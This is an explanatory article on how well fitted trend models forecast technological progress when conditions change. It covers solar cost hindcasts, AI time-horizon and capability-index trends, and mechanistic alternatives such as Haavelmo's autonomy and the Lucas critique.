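# Reliability of trend models of technological progress when conditions change

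## What trend models are and what can change beneath them

Technological forecasting means estimating what a technology will cost, how fast it will work or what it will be able to do in the future. Energy planners, chip makers and governments depend on it because a power grid or a factory takes years to build, and whether it pays off depends on future prices. The usual method is to collect past values of one quantity, fit a curve to them and extend the curve. This curve is called a trend model, and it is based only on those past values, without including what causes them to change.

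The past values to which a trend model is fitted arose under particular conditions, such as a level of investment, a way of manufacturing or a way of measuring. Extending the curve means assuming that those conditions will continue, and often they do. The dispute is over how inaccurate the forecasts become when conditions change, and whether any other method does better.

### Four curves

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in each equal period of time. The formula is y = a × 2^(t/T), where a is the starting value, t is the time elapsed and T is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. Money in a savings account at 7% annual interest doubles every ten years or slightly more, however large the balance. For a quantity that falls by a constant percentage, as many technology costs do, the exponent becomes -t/T, and T is the halving time.

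Moore's law is named after Gordon Moore, who observed that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling at regular intervals. Its general form covers any cost or performance figure that changes by a constant percentage per year. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) applied this general form to 53 technologies.

On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log y = log a + (log 2 / T) × t, which is the equation of a straight line. The shorter the doubling time, the steeper the line. Forecasters favour the logarithmic scale because steady percentage growth appears as a straight line, which they can extend with a ruler, and any change in the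 growth rate appears as a bend.

A power law has the formula y = a × x^b. Doubling x always multiplies y by the same factor. A pizza of twice the diameter has four times the area because b is 2. In technology the best-known power law is Wright's law, also called the experience curve, in which cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production (the total number of units ever made). If the fall is 20% per doubling, b is about −0.32. Wright's law relates cost to production rather than time, but if production grows exponentially, cost also falls exponentially over time, and Wright's law becomes hard to tell from Moore's. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, found that when one law forecasts too high or too low, the other usually errs in the same direction and by a similar amount.

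The logistic curve is S-shaped, with the formula y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))). K is the ceiling, r sets the speed of growth, and m is the date at which y reaches half the ceiling. A rumour in a school spreads this way. At first each pupil who knows it tells several who do not, and growth is close to exponential. Later, growth slows because most pupils have already heard it. Telephones and refrigerators have spread through households along much the same curve.

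Hyperbolic growth follows the formula y = a / (c − t), in which y increases without limit as t approaches the date c. For example, a driver stuck in traffic 60 kilometres from an appointment must average 60 km/h to arrive on time if an hour is left, 120 km/h if half an hour is left, and 240 km/h if a quarter of an hour is left. At the time of the appointment, the required speed is infinite. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the curve bends upwards even on a logarithmic scale. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic trend must fail before date c, but the formula doesn't show how.

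### Two yardsticks for AI

A forecaster needs a series of numbers to fit any of these curves. For solar panels, the forecaster can use dollars per watt, but AI capability has no natural unit, and two organisations have each created one.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The time horizon shows how difficult a task the model can manage, mainly in software work, not how long the model can run unattended.

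The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks. The scale is set arbitrarily by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models' scores and changes in how fast scores rise are meaningful.

Forecasters plot time horizons on a logarithmic scale and ECI on a linear scale. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of five ECI points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon when the index was new, so a steady rise in the index and a steady doubling of the horizon describe much the same progress. METR fits an exponential curve to its time-horizon data rather than a logistic one because it has seen no slowing, and because small changes in the data can greatly change the ceiling of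 a logistic curve fitted only to its early, rising part.

### Five kinds of change

A regime change is a change in the conditions that generated the past data. A break is the resulting shift in the level or slope of the series. The two may not happen at the same time. For instance, a factory can close months before its stocks run out and the price changes.

The simplest case is a jump in level. Suppose a government puts a 25% import duty on solar panels and sellers pass it on in full. The price buyers pay immediately rises by a quarter, then keeps falling at its old pace. On a logarithmic chart, the new line runs parallel to the old one, and a forecast from the old line is too low by the same proportion from then on.

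A change in slope is a change in the growth rate. For example, the price of a memory chip might go from halving every two years to halving every four. AI may be an example of a trend speeding up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's own version of ECI, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

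Sometimes a trend's slope changes because a driver starts growing faster or slower. A driver is an input whose growth moves the trend, such as cumulative production, research effort or computing power. If a solar panel's cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, it falls 20% a year when production doubles every year, but only about 11% a year when doubling takes two years. That slowdown appears as a break in a plot of cost against time but not in a plot of cost against cumulative production, because each doubling still cuts cost by 20%. It therefore matters which input's growth changed. In the Anthropic case, METR said it was confident that the obvious candidate, faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to build a model), did not cause the acceleration.

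A trend can also slow as it approaches a limit. No test score can exceed 100%, and the ECI formula reflects this. A model of capability C should score 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))) on a benchmark of difficulty D and slope α, which is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model at 145 should score 48% and a model at 150 should score 72%, a gain of 24 percentage points. By the same formula, going from 160 to 165 adds only about three points, although capability rises by the same amount. ECI is designed partly to avoid this problem, by linking easy benchmarks to hard ones through models that have taken both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the method, proposes using the combined scale to detect sudden accelerations.

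The last kind of change is in the measuring instrument, and the technology itself may not have changed at all. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 and rescored some existing models. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, and that of one version of the older GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because the older models scored lower and the newer ones higher, the trend line steepened, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The two estimates use largely the same models, though METR scored fewer on the new tasks. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented another METR update, which adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated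 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A measure that stays the same can still mislead if its scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A model series improving at a constant pace could appear to improve quickly over the first range and then slow down over the second.

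Other errors do less harm to a trend. In the LessWrong forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete each task. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every point by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The post leaves open whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the slope.

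### What a change does to a forecast

Suppose a quantity has doubled every 7 months for years and then, without warning, starts doubling every 4. The first rate comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which reported a doubling time of about seven months for AI time horizons since 2019. The second is close to METR's later figure of 131 days. A forecaster who keeps using the old trend gets the following results, with the quantity set to 1 when the rate changes.

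| Months after the change | Old trend | Actual value | Actual divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 8 | 2.4 |
| 24 | 10.8 | 64 | 5.9 |
| 36 | 35.3 | 512 | 14.5 |

After two years, the old trend gives growth of 2^(24/7), or about 10.8 times. The true figure is 2^(24/4), or 64 times, so the forecast is too low by a factor of about six. That factor doubles about every nine months, because the quantity now gains 1/4 − 1/7 = 3/28 of a doubling on the forecast each month. The old trend reaches 64 times only after 42 months, a year and a half late.

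The change is hard to detect early on. After three months the gap is 25%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in a measurement such as METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon, 214 minutes with an interval from 117 to 480. Even when the gap is clear, its cause may not be. A value at twice the forecast could come from a single jump or from a change in slope nine months earlier. A year later, the forecast would still be off by a factor of two if the cause was a jump, but by a factor of nearly five if it was a change in slope.

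Anthropic's recent models raised this problem. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could support the view that progress took one step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise continued at the same rate, but argues that this view fails once the company's unreleased models are included.

### Other ways to forecast, and how to score them

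A mechanistic model calculates a quantity from its causes, so the forecast changes when a cause does. An epidemic model, for example, might use the number of contacts people have, the chance of infection at each contact and how long patients stay infectious. If schools close, the modeller can lower the number of contacts, and the forecast falls the same day. A curve fitted to last month's cases changes only after the number of cases does. Wright's law falls between the two types. It includes a driver, cumulative production, but it is still a fitted curve and doesn't explain why making more of something makes it cheaper.

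Forecasts can also be formal, calculated from stated equations and inputs that another person can rerun, or informal, reached by weighing evidence in the head or in discussion without an explicit model. In practice people mix the two. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast from January 2026 of the longest 50% time horizon at the end of that year. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, a calculation that anyone can repeat. Cotra then used judgement to raise the central guess to 24 hours, because progress might recently have sped up, and to put the 20th percentile at about 15 hours and the 80th at about 40.

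Researchers use hindcasts to test a forecasting method without waiting years for the result. They make a forecast using only the data available at some past date, score it against what happened, then move the date forward and repeat. Farmer and Lafond tested their version of Moore's law this way. Hindcasts can still be biased, because the tester already knows the outcome and may choose a curve that fits it. The data may also have been revised since the forecast date. Epoch AI, for example, refits its whole index as new results come in, so an AI model's score can change even if nobody has tested that model again. A fair hindcast would need the scores as they stood on the forecast date.

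Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated ranges contain the outcome as often as they claim, so that about eighty of a hundred 80% ranges turn out right. Cotra's 60% range was 15 to 40 hours. By March, after METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the forecast much too conservative. A single miss would be little evidence of poor calibration, since a 60% range should miss four times in ten, and METR's estimate was imprecise, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Good calibration also isn't enough to make a forecast useful, because a range wide enough to hold almost any outcome will rarely be wrong, but planners can't act on it.

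Forecasters who agree on all these terms still disagree about what to do when conditions may change. Some would extend the trend, because it may already have continued through many changes that looked decisive at the time. Others would model the mechanism behind the trend, so that the forecast accounts for the new conditions directly. A third group would expect breaks and use methods that recover quickly from unforeseen changes. A fourth would rely on judgement, alone or added to a model, because they think people can take account of news that no model yet includes.

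## The case for extending the fitted trend

Forecasters can extend a trend without assuming that conditions will stay the same. Any long series of past costs covers years in which material prices rose and fell, factories opened and closed, and governments changed their policies. If a trend model forecast reasonably well through those changes, its past errors give a fair idea of how wrong its next forecast may be. Researchers around J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond at the University of Oxford have developed this position furthest. They measured the errors of trend models on dozens of technologies and used those errors to put a range around each new forecast.

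### A random walk with drift

In its general form, Moore's law describes a smooth curve, but real costs move unevenly. Instead of extending a straight line on a logarithmic scale, Farmer and Lafond treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, in which this year's log cost equals last year's plus a constant step plus a random disturbance:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. The disturbance n averages zero, and its standard deviation K measures how widely the yearly changes scatter around the drift. If μ is −0.10 and K is 0.15, cost falls by about 10% in a typical year, but it rises in roughly one year out of four.

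With a fitted line, a year of high costs is a temporary departure, and the next year's forecast returns to the line. In a random walk, the disturbance is permanent, so each forecast starts from the latest observation. This helps after a jump in level, such as the 25% import duty on solar panels in the earlier example. A forecaster who updates after the duty starts from the new price and continues at almost the old rate, because the duty adds 0.22 to the log price, which changes the estimated drift by only about 0.01 a year if the fitting window covers 20 years.

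Farmer and Lafond estimated the drift by averaging the m most recent yearly changes in log cost. All but the first and last log costs cancel out, so the estimate is (y(t) − y(t − m)) / m. K is the standard deviation of the same m changes. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest log cost plus τ times the estimated drift.

This forecast can go wrong in two ways. New disturbances accumulate, and τ independent disturbances have a combined variance of K²τ. The estimated drift is also inexact. Its variance is K²/m, and because the forecaster multiplies the drift by τ, it contributes K²τ²/m to the variance of the forecast. Adding the two and taking the square root gives the standard deviation of the forecast error:

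K × √(τ + τ²/m)

With K = 0.15 and m = 20, the standard deviation of the forecast error is about 0.15 after one year, 0.58 after ten and 0.95 after twenty. When the forecast horizon is longer than the fitting window, uncertainty about the drift adds more to the error than the accumulated disturbances do. The forecaster also has to estimate K, which makes very large errors more likely than a normal distribution would imply. Measured in units of the estimated K, the errors follow Student's t-distribution, and their expected square is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3) than if K were known. That factor is 2 for a window of five changes and about 1.1 for a window of twenty.

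In real cost data, better-than-average years tend to follow one another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting a fraction θ of each year's disturbance carry over into the next, so that the total disturbance is n(t) = v(t) + θ × v(t − 1), where the v's are independent. They left the central forecast unchanged and widened the range around it. Over long horizons, the carryover multiplies the forecast variance by roughly (1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²). Their value of θ = 0.63 nearly doubles the variance and makes the range about 1.4 times as wide.

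### More than 6,000 hindcasts

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polyethylene and beer, and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall. For each of the other 53, they went back to every possible past year, fitted the model to the previous five yearly changes, and forecast every later year in the series, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They used only five changes because most of the series are short and a longer window would have left fewer forecasts to score.

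Forecast errors for different technologies are not directly comparable, because technologies that improved faster generally did so more erratically. Transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year in log terms, with a K of 0.24, while the figures for American milk were 0.02 and 0.02. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided every error by the technology's estimated K and by the growth factor for its horizon. If the model is right, the adjusted errors for milk at two years and transistors at fifteen years should come from the same t-distribution. They did, to a good approximation, and Farmer and Lafond say the errors "collapse" onto one distribution. This means a forecaster with 15 observations of one technology can use the error record of all 53.

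The agreement is partly a result of fitting, because Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to match the size of the errors they had observed. When they averaged the values estimated from individual technologies, they got only 0.25, and their statistical tests rejected that value. With θ at zero, the predicted squared errors were too small by about half. The overall width of the range is therefore not independent evidence for the model. The growth of the errors with the forecast horizon is better evidence, since a single value of θ had to match 20 horizons at once. If slopes had often changed by large amounts, the errors could have grown faster than the formula allows, and Farmer and Lafond found no strong sign of this.

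At horizons beyond about 11 years, costs tended to fall a little less than forecast, though few series were long enough to test this.

### The solar forecast and what followed

For solar modules (the panels without installation), Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly cost changes up to 2013, when a watt of capacity cost $0.82. They estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15, which give a median forecast for 2030 of about $0.15 a watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.18. They estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

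For 2019, the same calculation gives a median of 45 cents and a 95% range from 16 cents to $1.29. The actual price that year was 38 cents in 2019 dollars, according to Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity*. Prices therefore fell slightly faster than the median forecast, and adjusting for inflation between 2013 and 2019 widens the gap a little. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* describes another steep fall in module prices between 2022 and 2025, then roughly stable prices into early 2026. Checking the forecast against these later years takes some care, because the longer price series in Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) joins three sources and, from 2010 onward, uses benchmark prices for modules sold in Europe.

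The outcome fell within the forecast's range, but the range was wide enough to include most plausible outcomes. The median forecast was close to the outcome, which is more informative. Farmer and Lafond reached that median without any information about Chinese factories, subsidies or cell designs.

The cost of solar electricity is harder to judge because it also depends on installation, finance and sunshine. By 2025 it was 89% lower than in 2010, according to figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) in TaiyangNews' *IRENA*. But the fall has stopped for now. IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025) shows a rise of 0.6% in 2024, and Balkan Green Energy News (2026) reports that the cost stayed at $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025. A forecast that extended a trend of −0.10 a year would now be about 20% too low. If the cost of solar electricity is as volatile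 as that of solar modules, this error is less than one standard deviation, so the trend's defenders can reasonably call it noise. IRENA projects that the cost will fall further by 2035, but more slowly than in the past decade. The choice of measure also matters, since the cost of building a solar plant still fell by more than 10% in 2024.

### Rival laws with similar errors

Moore's law uses only the date, so a law that uses more information should predict better. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* by running hindcasts on 62 technologies with six laws. Three were Moore's law, Wright's law, and Wright's law with a one-year delay. In Goddard's law, cost depends on annual production because larger factories are cheaper to run per unit. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen's law combines annual and cumulative production, and Nordhaus's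 combines cumulative production with the date.

Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse at short horizons, and the law of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen did worse at long ones. Nordhaus's law fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the final comparison. They attributed this to overfitting, in which a model uses an extra parameter to fit random variation in the data. The differences between the laws were small. The typical error varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

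Nagy and colleagues also made a solar forecast, which has been less accurate than the later one for modules. Extending Moore's law from data ending in 2009, they forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030. By their rule of thumb, large solar plants produce electricity at about two-thirds of the household cost. IRENA's 2025 world average of 4.4 cents for large plants then corresponds to about 6.6 cents for a household, close to their forecast for 2020. The comparison is rough, and inflation explains part of the delay, but the central forecast was too optimistic.

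*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* later compared Wright's law with Moore's law across 51 technologies. Its hindcasts gave Wright's law a considerable advantage by using actual later production figures, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. Even so, Wright's law performed only slightly better, mostly at the longest horizons, where few forecasts were available. The two laws made similar predictions because production had grown steadily. For solar modules, Wright's law implied that log cost would fall by 0.1209 a year, and Moore's law implied a fall of 0.1213.

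Extrapolators can take this as evidence that knowing a driver adds little to a forecast as long as the driver grows steadily. It is weak evidence about what happens when the driver's growth changes, because the data contain few examples of that.

### Why a trend might outlast its causes

The hindcasts show that cost trends have often continued. The argument that they will continue depends on a few claims about why they have done so.

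One reason to extend a fitted trend is that a broad trend averages over many causes that nobody observes separately. The price of a solar module depends on factors including silicon prices, wafer thickness, factory size, cell efficiency and shipping. Suppose that 25 independent sources of improvement contribute equally to the yearly fall in cost, and that each one's contribution varies from year to year by as much as its average size. The total then varies by only a fifth of its average size. Extending the total therefore produces a smaller percentage error than the large ones a forecaster would make in trying to predict each contribution.

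The averaging works only if the causes are independent. A credit crisis or a shortage of an essential material affects many of them at once, and adding more causes doesn't cancel out the shared effect. In the 2000s, for example, solar power prices rose for several years as material costs went up. Nagy and colleagues reported that industry experts expected this departure from the long-run trend to be short-lived, and prices did return to the trend.

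Another argument for extending a trend is that by the time one technique reaches its limit, engineers have usually developed the next, because customers and investors expect the improvement to continue. The number of transistors on a chip, for example, kept growing after the end of Dennard scaling, the rule by which smaller transistors used proportionally less power. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, describes a test by Zhang and colleagues, who fitted Moore's law to processors from 1970 to 2014 and forecast the next four years. Every transistor count from those four years fell within their forecast ranges. Four years is a short test, but it covered a period when many people already doubted the trend. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) make the general point that the cost of an improving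 technology can be predictable even if the innovations that lower it are not.

Extrapolators also point to the poor record of people who expected trends to end. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of solar costs for 2010 to 2020 from nine teams that build large models of energy, the economy and the climate. On average, the projected cost of a solar power system fell by 2.6% a year, and no projection reached 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. Many such models assume a floor cost, below which the cost will never fall, but actual solar costs have repeatedly fallen below these floors. Way and colleagues note that a 2010 forecast for 2020, which extended the trend using a simple form of Wright's law, was far more accurate than any of the model projections made at the time.

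This comparison makes trend models look slightly better than they are. The modelling teams presented their figures as projections under given assumptions, not as forecasts. Many of the models already used Wright's law, so their errors came largely from the limits that modellers had placed on it. Trend models can also be too cautious. The same 2024 review describes a test on six energy technologies in which both expert estimates and fitted trends underestimated how fast costs would fall. Experts are sometimes too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that, for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three.

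People who fit a ceiling to a growing technology may also predict the end of its growth too soon because of a statistical bias. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, Wagenvoort (2026) found that the standard ways of fitting an S-curve tend to put the ceiling too low, and that this bias can persist even when the data cover the first 30% of the curve.

The last claim is that a simple model leaves its user few opportunities to introduce bias. A forecaster with a stake in solar power can adjust a detailed model in dozens of places until it gives the answer they want. The random walk has a drift and a volatility, both calculated from the data, and one value of θ shared by all technologies. The forecaster still makes some choices, including the measure, the starting year and θ. Farmer and Lafond used a θ of 0.63 for their solar forecast, while *How well do experience curves predict technological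 progress?* used 0.23 for the same model a year later. The lower value makes the forecast range about an eighth narrower. But anyone can see these choices and rerun the forecast with different ones.

### A shift in slope

Suppose the conditions behind a trend change on the day of the forecast, and the annual drift shifts by D without the forecaster noticing. After τ years the forecast is off by D × τ, in addition to the ordinary noise.

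This example uses the simple version of the model, without correlated disturbances, with K at 0.15, a fitting window of 20 years and D at 0.10 a year. If a technology's log cost had been falling by 0.10 a year, as with solar modules, this value of D means that the cost stops falling. After 3 years the bias is 0.30 and the standard deviation of the ordinary error is 0.28, so the bias is about 1.1 standard deviations. After 10 years the bias is 1.00 and the standard deviation is 0.58, so the bias is 1.7 standard deviations. By then the actual cost is typically 2.7 times the forecast, and a range that should contain 95% of outcomes misses about 40% of them.

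A longer fitting window makes this worse. The table gives the bias as a multiple of the stated standard deviation, for the same shift and K.

| Fitting window | After 3 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 20 years | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 80 years | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The bias is the same in every row, but the stated range narrows as the window lengthens, because more data reduce τ²/m, the term that covers uncertainty about the drift. While the drift stays constant, the narrower range is a real gain in accuracy. After a shift, the forecaster has a precise estimate of the old drift. At very long horizons the ratio approaches D × √m / K, which is 1.5 for the 5-year window, 3 for the 20-year window and 6 for the 80-year window. A long window also delays the recovery, because the old drift affects the estimate until all the years before the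 shift have dropped out of the window.

Correlated disturbances widen the range around the central forecast without changing its bias, so the bias is smaller relative to that range. With θ = 0.63 and a 20-year window, it is only 0.9 standard deviations after 3 years and 1.3 after 10.

### How far the 53 series contain breaks

Farmer and Lafond point to several clear breaks in their data. They did not model these breaks, so the forecast errors they measured include the effects. In the solar series, prices moved far from the trend in the early 2000s, which raised the estimate of K and widened the forecast. They conclude that breaks happen but are not large or common enough to make forecasting impossible. In support of this, when they lengthened the fitting window from 4 to 16 yearly changes, the errors shrank about as much as they should if each technology's drift were constant. If large shifts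 in slope had been frequent, adding older data would eventually have made the forecasts worse. However, fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data for windows longer than 16 changes.

The main hindcasts are a less demanding test of breaks than their number suggests. Each estimates the drift from only five changes, so uncertainty about the drift accounts for two-thirds of the expected squared error at 10 years and four-fifths at 20. This makes the forecast range so wide that a moderate shift in slope is hard to detect. In the top row of the table, even a complete halt in solar's progress never produces a forecast error above 1.5 standard deviations.

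The choice of technologies also makes the result look better than it should, though by how much is unclear. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including crude oil, whose cost showed no trend, and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by 0.13 a year in log terms. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of improving technologies, but the test for improvement used each complete series, including years that a forecaster at the time had not yet seen. A technology whose cost fell for ten years and then rose for ten would probably have failed the test, so the sample would have excluded a trend that broke. Farmer and Lafond checked that their results held when they removed half the technologies at random, but this check can't reveal the bias because the remaining technologies had all passed the same test.

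According to Way and colleagues, costs have stayed roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies. A forecaster therefore has more reason to doubt the trend for a new technology after only five years of falling costs, because it's too early to tell whether it is one of the exceptions. This is less of a concern for solar modules, which by 2013 had become cheaper over more than three decades.

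The series are also unevenly spread over history. Farmer and Lafond class 39 of the 53 as chemicals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Those series end just before the 1973 oil crisis, which multiplied the price of the main raw material for plastics and many other chemicals. The hindcasts for the largest group in the sample therefore mostly end before the best-known change in conditions of the period.

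Even a complete sample would average forecast errors over every possible forecast year, and in most of those years nothing decisive was about to happen. That average is the right guide for a forecaster who knows only a technology's past costs. A forecaster who learns that a subsidy will end next year, or that a factory has doubled its research staff, has reason to expect a larger error than usual, but the pooled record doesn't show how much larger.

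## The case for modelling the mechanism

A forecaster who learns that a solar subsidy will end next year needs to know how the subsidy has affected the price of panels. If the subsidy stayed the same throughout the price record, the forecaster can't estimate this effect from past prices. They have to work out what determines the price, including how many panels buyers order because of the subsidy and how costs depend on the number ordered. Supporters of mechanistic models argue that this is the only way to forecast the effect of a change that the data do not contain. Much of their case comes from economics, because governments often want to know what a policy will do before anyone has tried it.

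### A car on a flat road

In 1944, the economist Trygve Haavelmo described testing a car on a flat, dry road. The tests could produce a very accurate relation between accelerator position and top speed, which a driver could use to hold any chosen speed. But the relation would not explain how the car works, and it could fail as soon as any working part changed. Haavelmo contrasted it with the laws of thermodynamics and friction, which describe one part of the car correctly whatever happens to the others.

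A change in the road can also make a forecast based on past tests wrong. Suppose a car weighs 1,500 kilograms, has ordinary air and tyre resistance, and reaches 100 km/h on the flat with 13 kilowatts at the wheels. On a 5% slope, the same power gives only about 50 km/h, because pulling the car uphill takes more force than overcoming air and tyre resistance did at 100 km/h. A forecaster who relies on the flat-road tests will predict about twice the actual speed, but an engineer who also knows the car's weight can calculate the new speed before anyone drives up the hill.

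Haavelmo took the term autonomy from his colleague Ragnar Frisch and used it to describe how well a relation holds when other parts of the system change. An economy could be arranged in many ways, and the more of those arrangements a relation holds under, the greater its autonomy. The relation between a car's accelerator and its speed has little autonomy because it depends on the engine, the tyres and the road all staying as they were.

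Haavelmo also explained why a fitted model often lacks a factor that it will need later. A factor can have a large potential influence on an outcome and still show no influence in the data because it never varied. On a flat test track, slope explains none of the differences in a car's speed, so a careful statistician leaves it out. The model then can't explain why the car's speed changes at the first hill. He thought this problem was often more difficult for economists than finding simple relations.

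### A tax credit that comes and goes

The mechanism of an economy includes people's plans, which depend on what they expect the government to do. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that a relation estimated under one policy can stop holding when the policy changes, because the people whose behaviour it describes change their plans. Economists call this the Lucas critique.

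One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that buy machinery. Suppose the credit refunds 10% of the price of a $100 machine. The company cares about the cost of using the machine for a year, which is the price it pays, plus a year's cost of capital, minus what the machine is worth at the end. Lucas put the cost of capital at 14% a year and wear at 15%. Used machines compete with new ones, so if buyers of new machines still get 10% off next year, a used machine also loses 10% of its value.

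| Situation | Price plus cost of capital | Expected value after a year | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit, now or later | $114.00 | $85.00 | $29.00 |
| Permanent credit | $102.60 | $76.50 | $26.10 |
| Occasional credit, absent this year | $114.00 | $83.30 | $30.70 |
| Occasional credit, available this year | $102.60 | $85.00 | $17.60 |

A permanent credit saves the company only $2.90 a year, because it lowers the machine's resale value by most of the discount. The occasional credit in the table lasts one year at a time and returns after five years on average. A company that buys while it is available pays the reduced price and can expect the machine to be worth its full used price a year later. This saves the company $13.10 compared with buying in a year without the credit, about 4.5 times the saving from a permanent credit. In Lucas's model, investment rises in proportion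 to the saving, so a forecaster who treats the occasional credit as permanent will predict less than a quarter of the true response.

Lucas criticised a method used by the economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson that treated every tax change as permanent. He granted that their forecasts would be right if companies believed the changes were permanent. He also expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller in practice, because his calculation assumes that companies adjust fully within a year.

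Lucas's critique is narrower than its reputation suggests, because it mainly concerns the use of models to compare policies. He accepted that large economic models forecast well in the short term, partly because forecasters kept correcting them for recent errors, and he wrote that his argument only occasionally matters for such forecasts. He also thought that even a better model could predict people's responses only when they understand the new policy as a stable rule. He doubted that anyone could work out what rule companies had inferred from the American investment tax credit of 1962, because the credit was so new.

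Later studies of the Phillips curve, the relation between unemployment and the growth of wages or prices, tested whether such relations shift. Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, used British data from 1857 to 1987 and American data from 1892 to 1987. They found sizeable shifts in wage equations when the behaviour of inflation changed. The two largest came at the end of the classical gold standard in 1914 and the collapse of the Bretton Woods currency system in the late 1960s. Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, studied the American central bank's turn against inflation in October 1979. He found little direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982, but the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates did shift. Lucas's mechanism therefore seems to be real, but a forecaster who knew about it in 1979 would not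 have known which relation would change first, or that the Phillips curve would hold for another two years.

### What the argument assumes

The general argument for mechanistic models starts from the claim that a fitted trend results from underlying relations. Most forecasters who extrapolate trends would accept this, since they explain the steady trend in solar prices by saying that many separate improvements average out.

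A mechanistic model also assumes that a regime change alters some relations and leaves others intact. The end of a subsidy changes how many solar panels people buy, but it doesn't change how much energy a factory needs to melt silicon. Physical relations usually hold when conditions change, but those involving human behaviour are less reliable, as the tax credit shows. If a change affected every relation at once, the model would have no stable relations on which to base a prediction.

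The argument is weaker when it assumes that the modeller can tell in advance which relations will hold when conditions change. Haavelmo called the search for autonomous relations an art. No statistical test on the old data can find them, because those data cover only the old conditions, and any relation that looks basic may depend on a deeper one. Economists before Lucas thought their equations for consumption and investment were the stable part of the economy. The builders of large energy models thought the same of their floor costs for solar power, but actual costs later fell below those floors.

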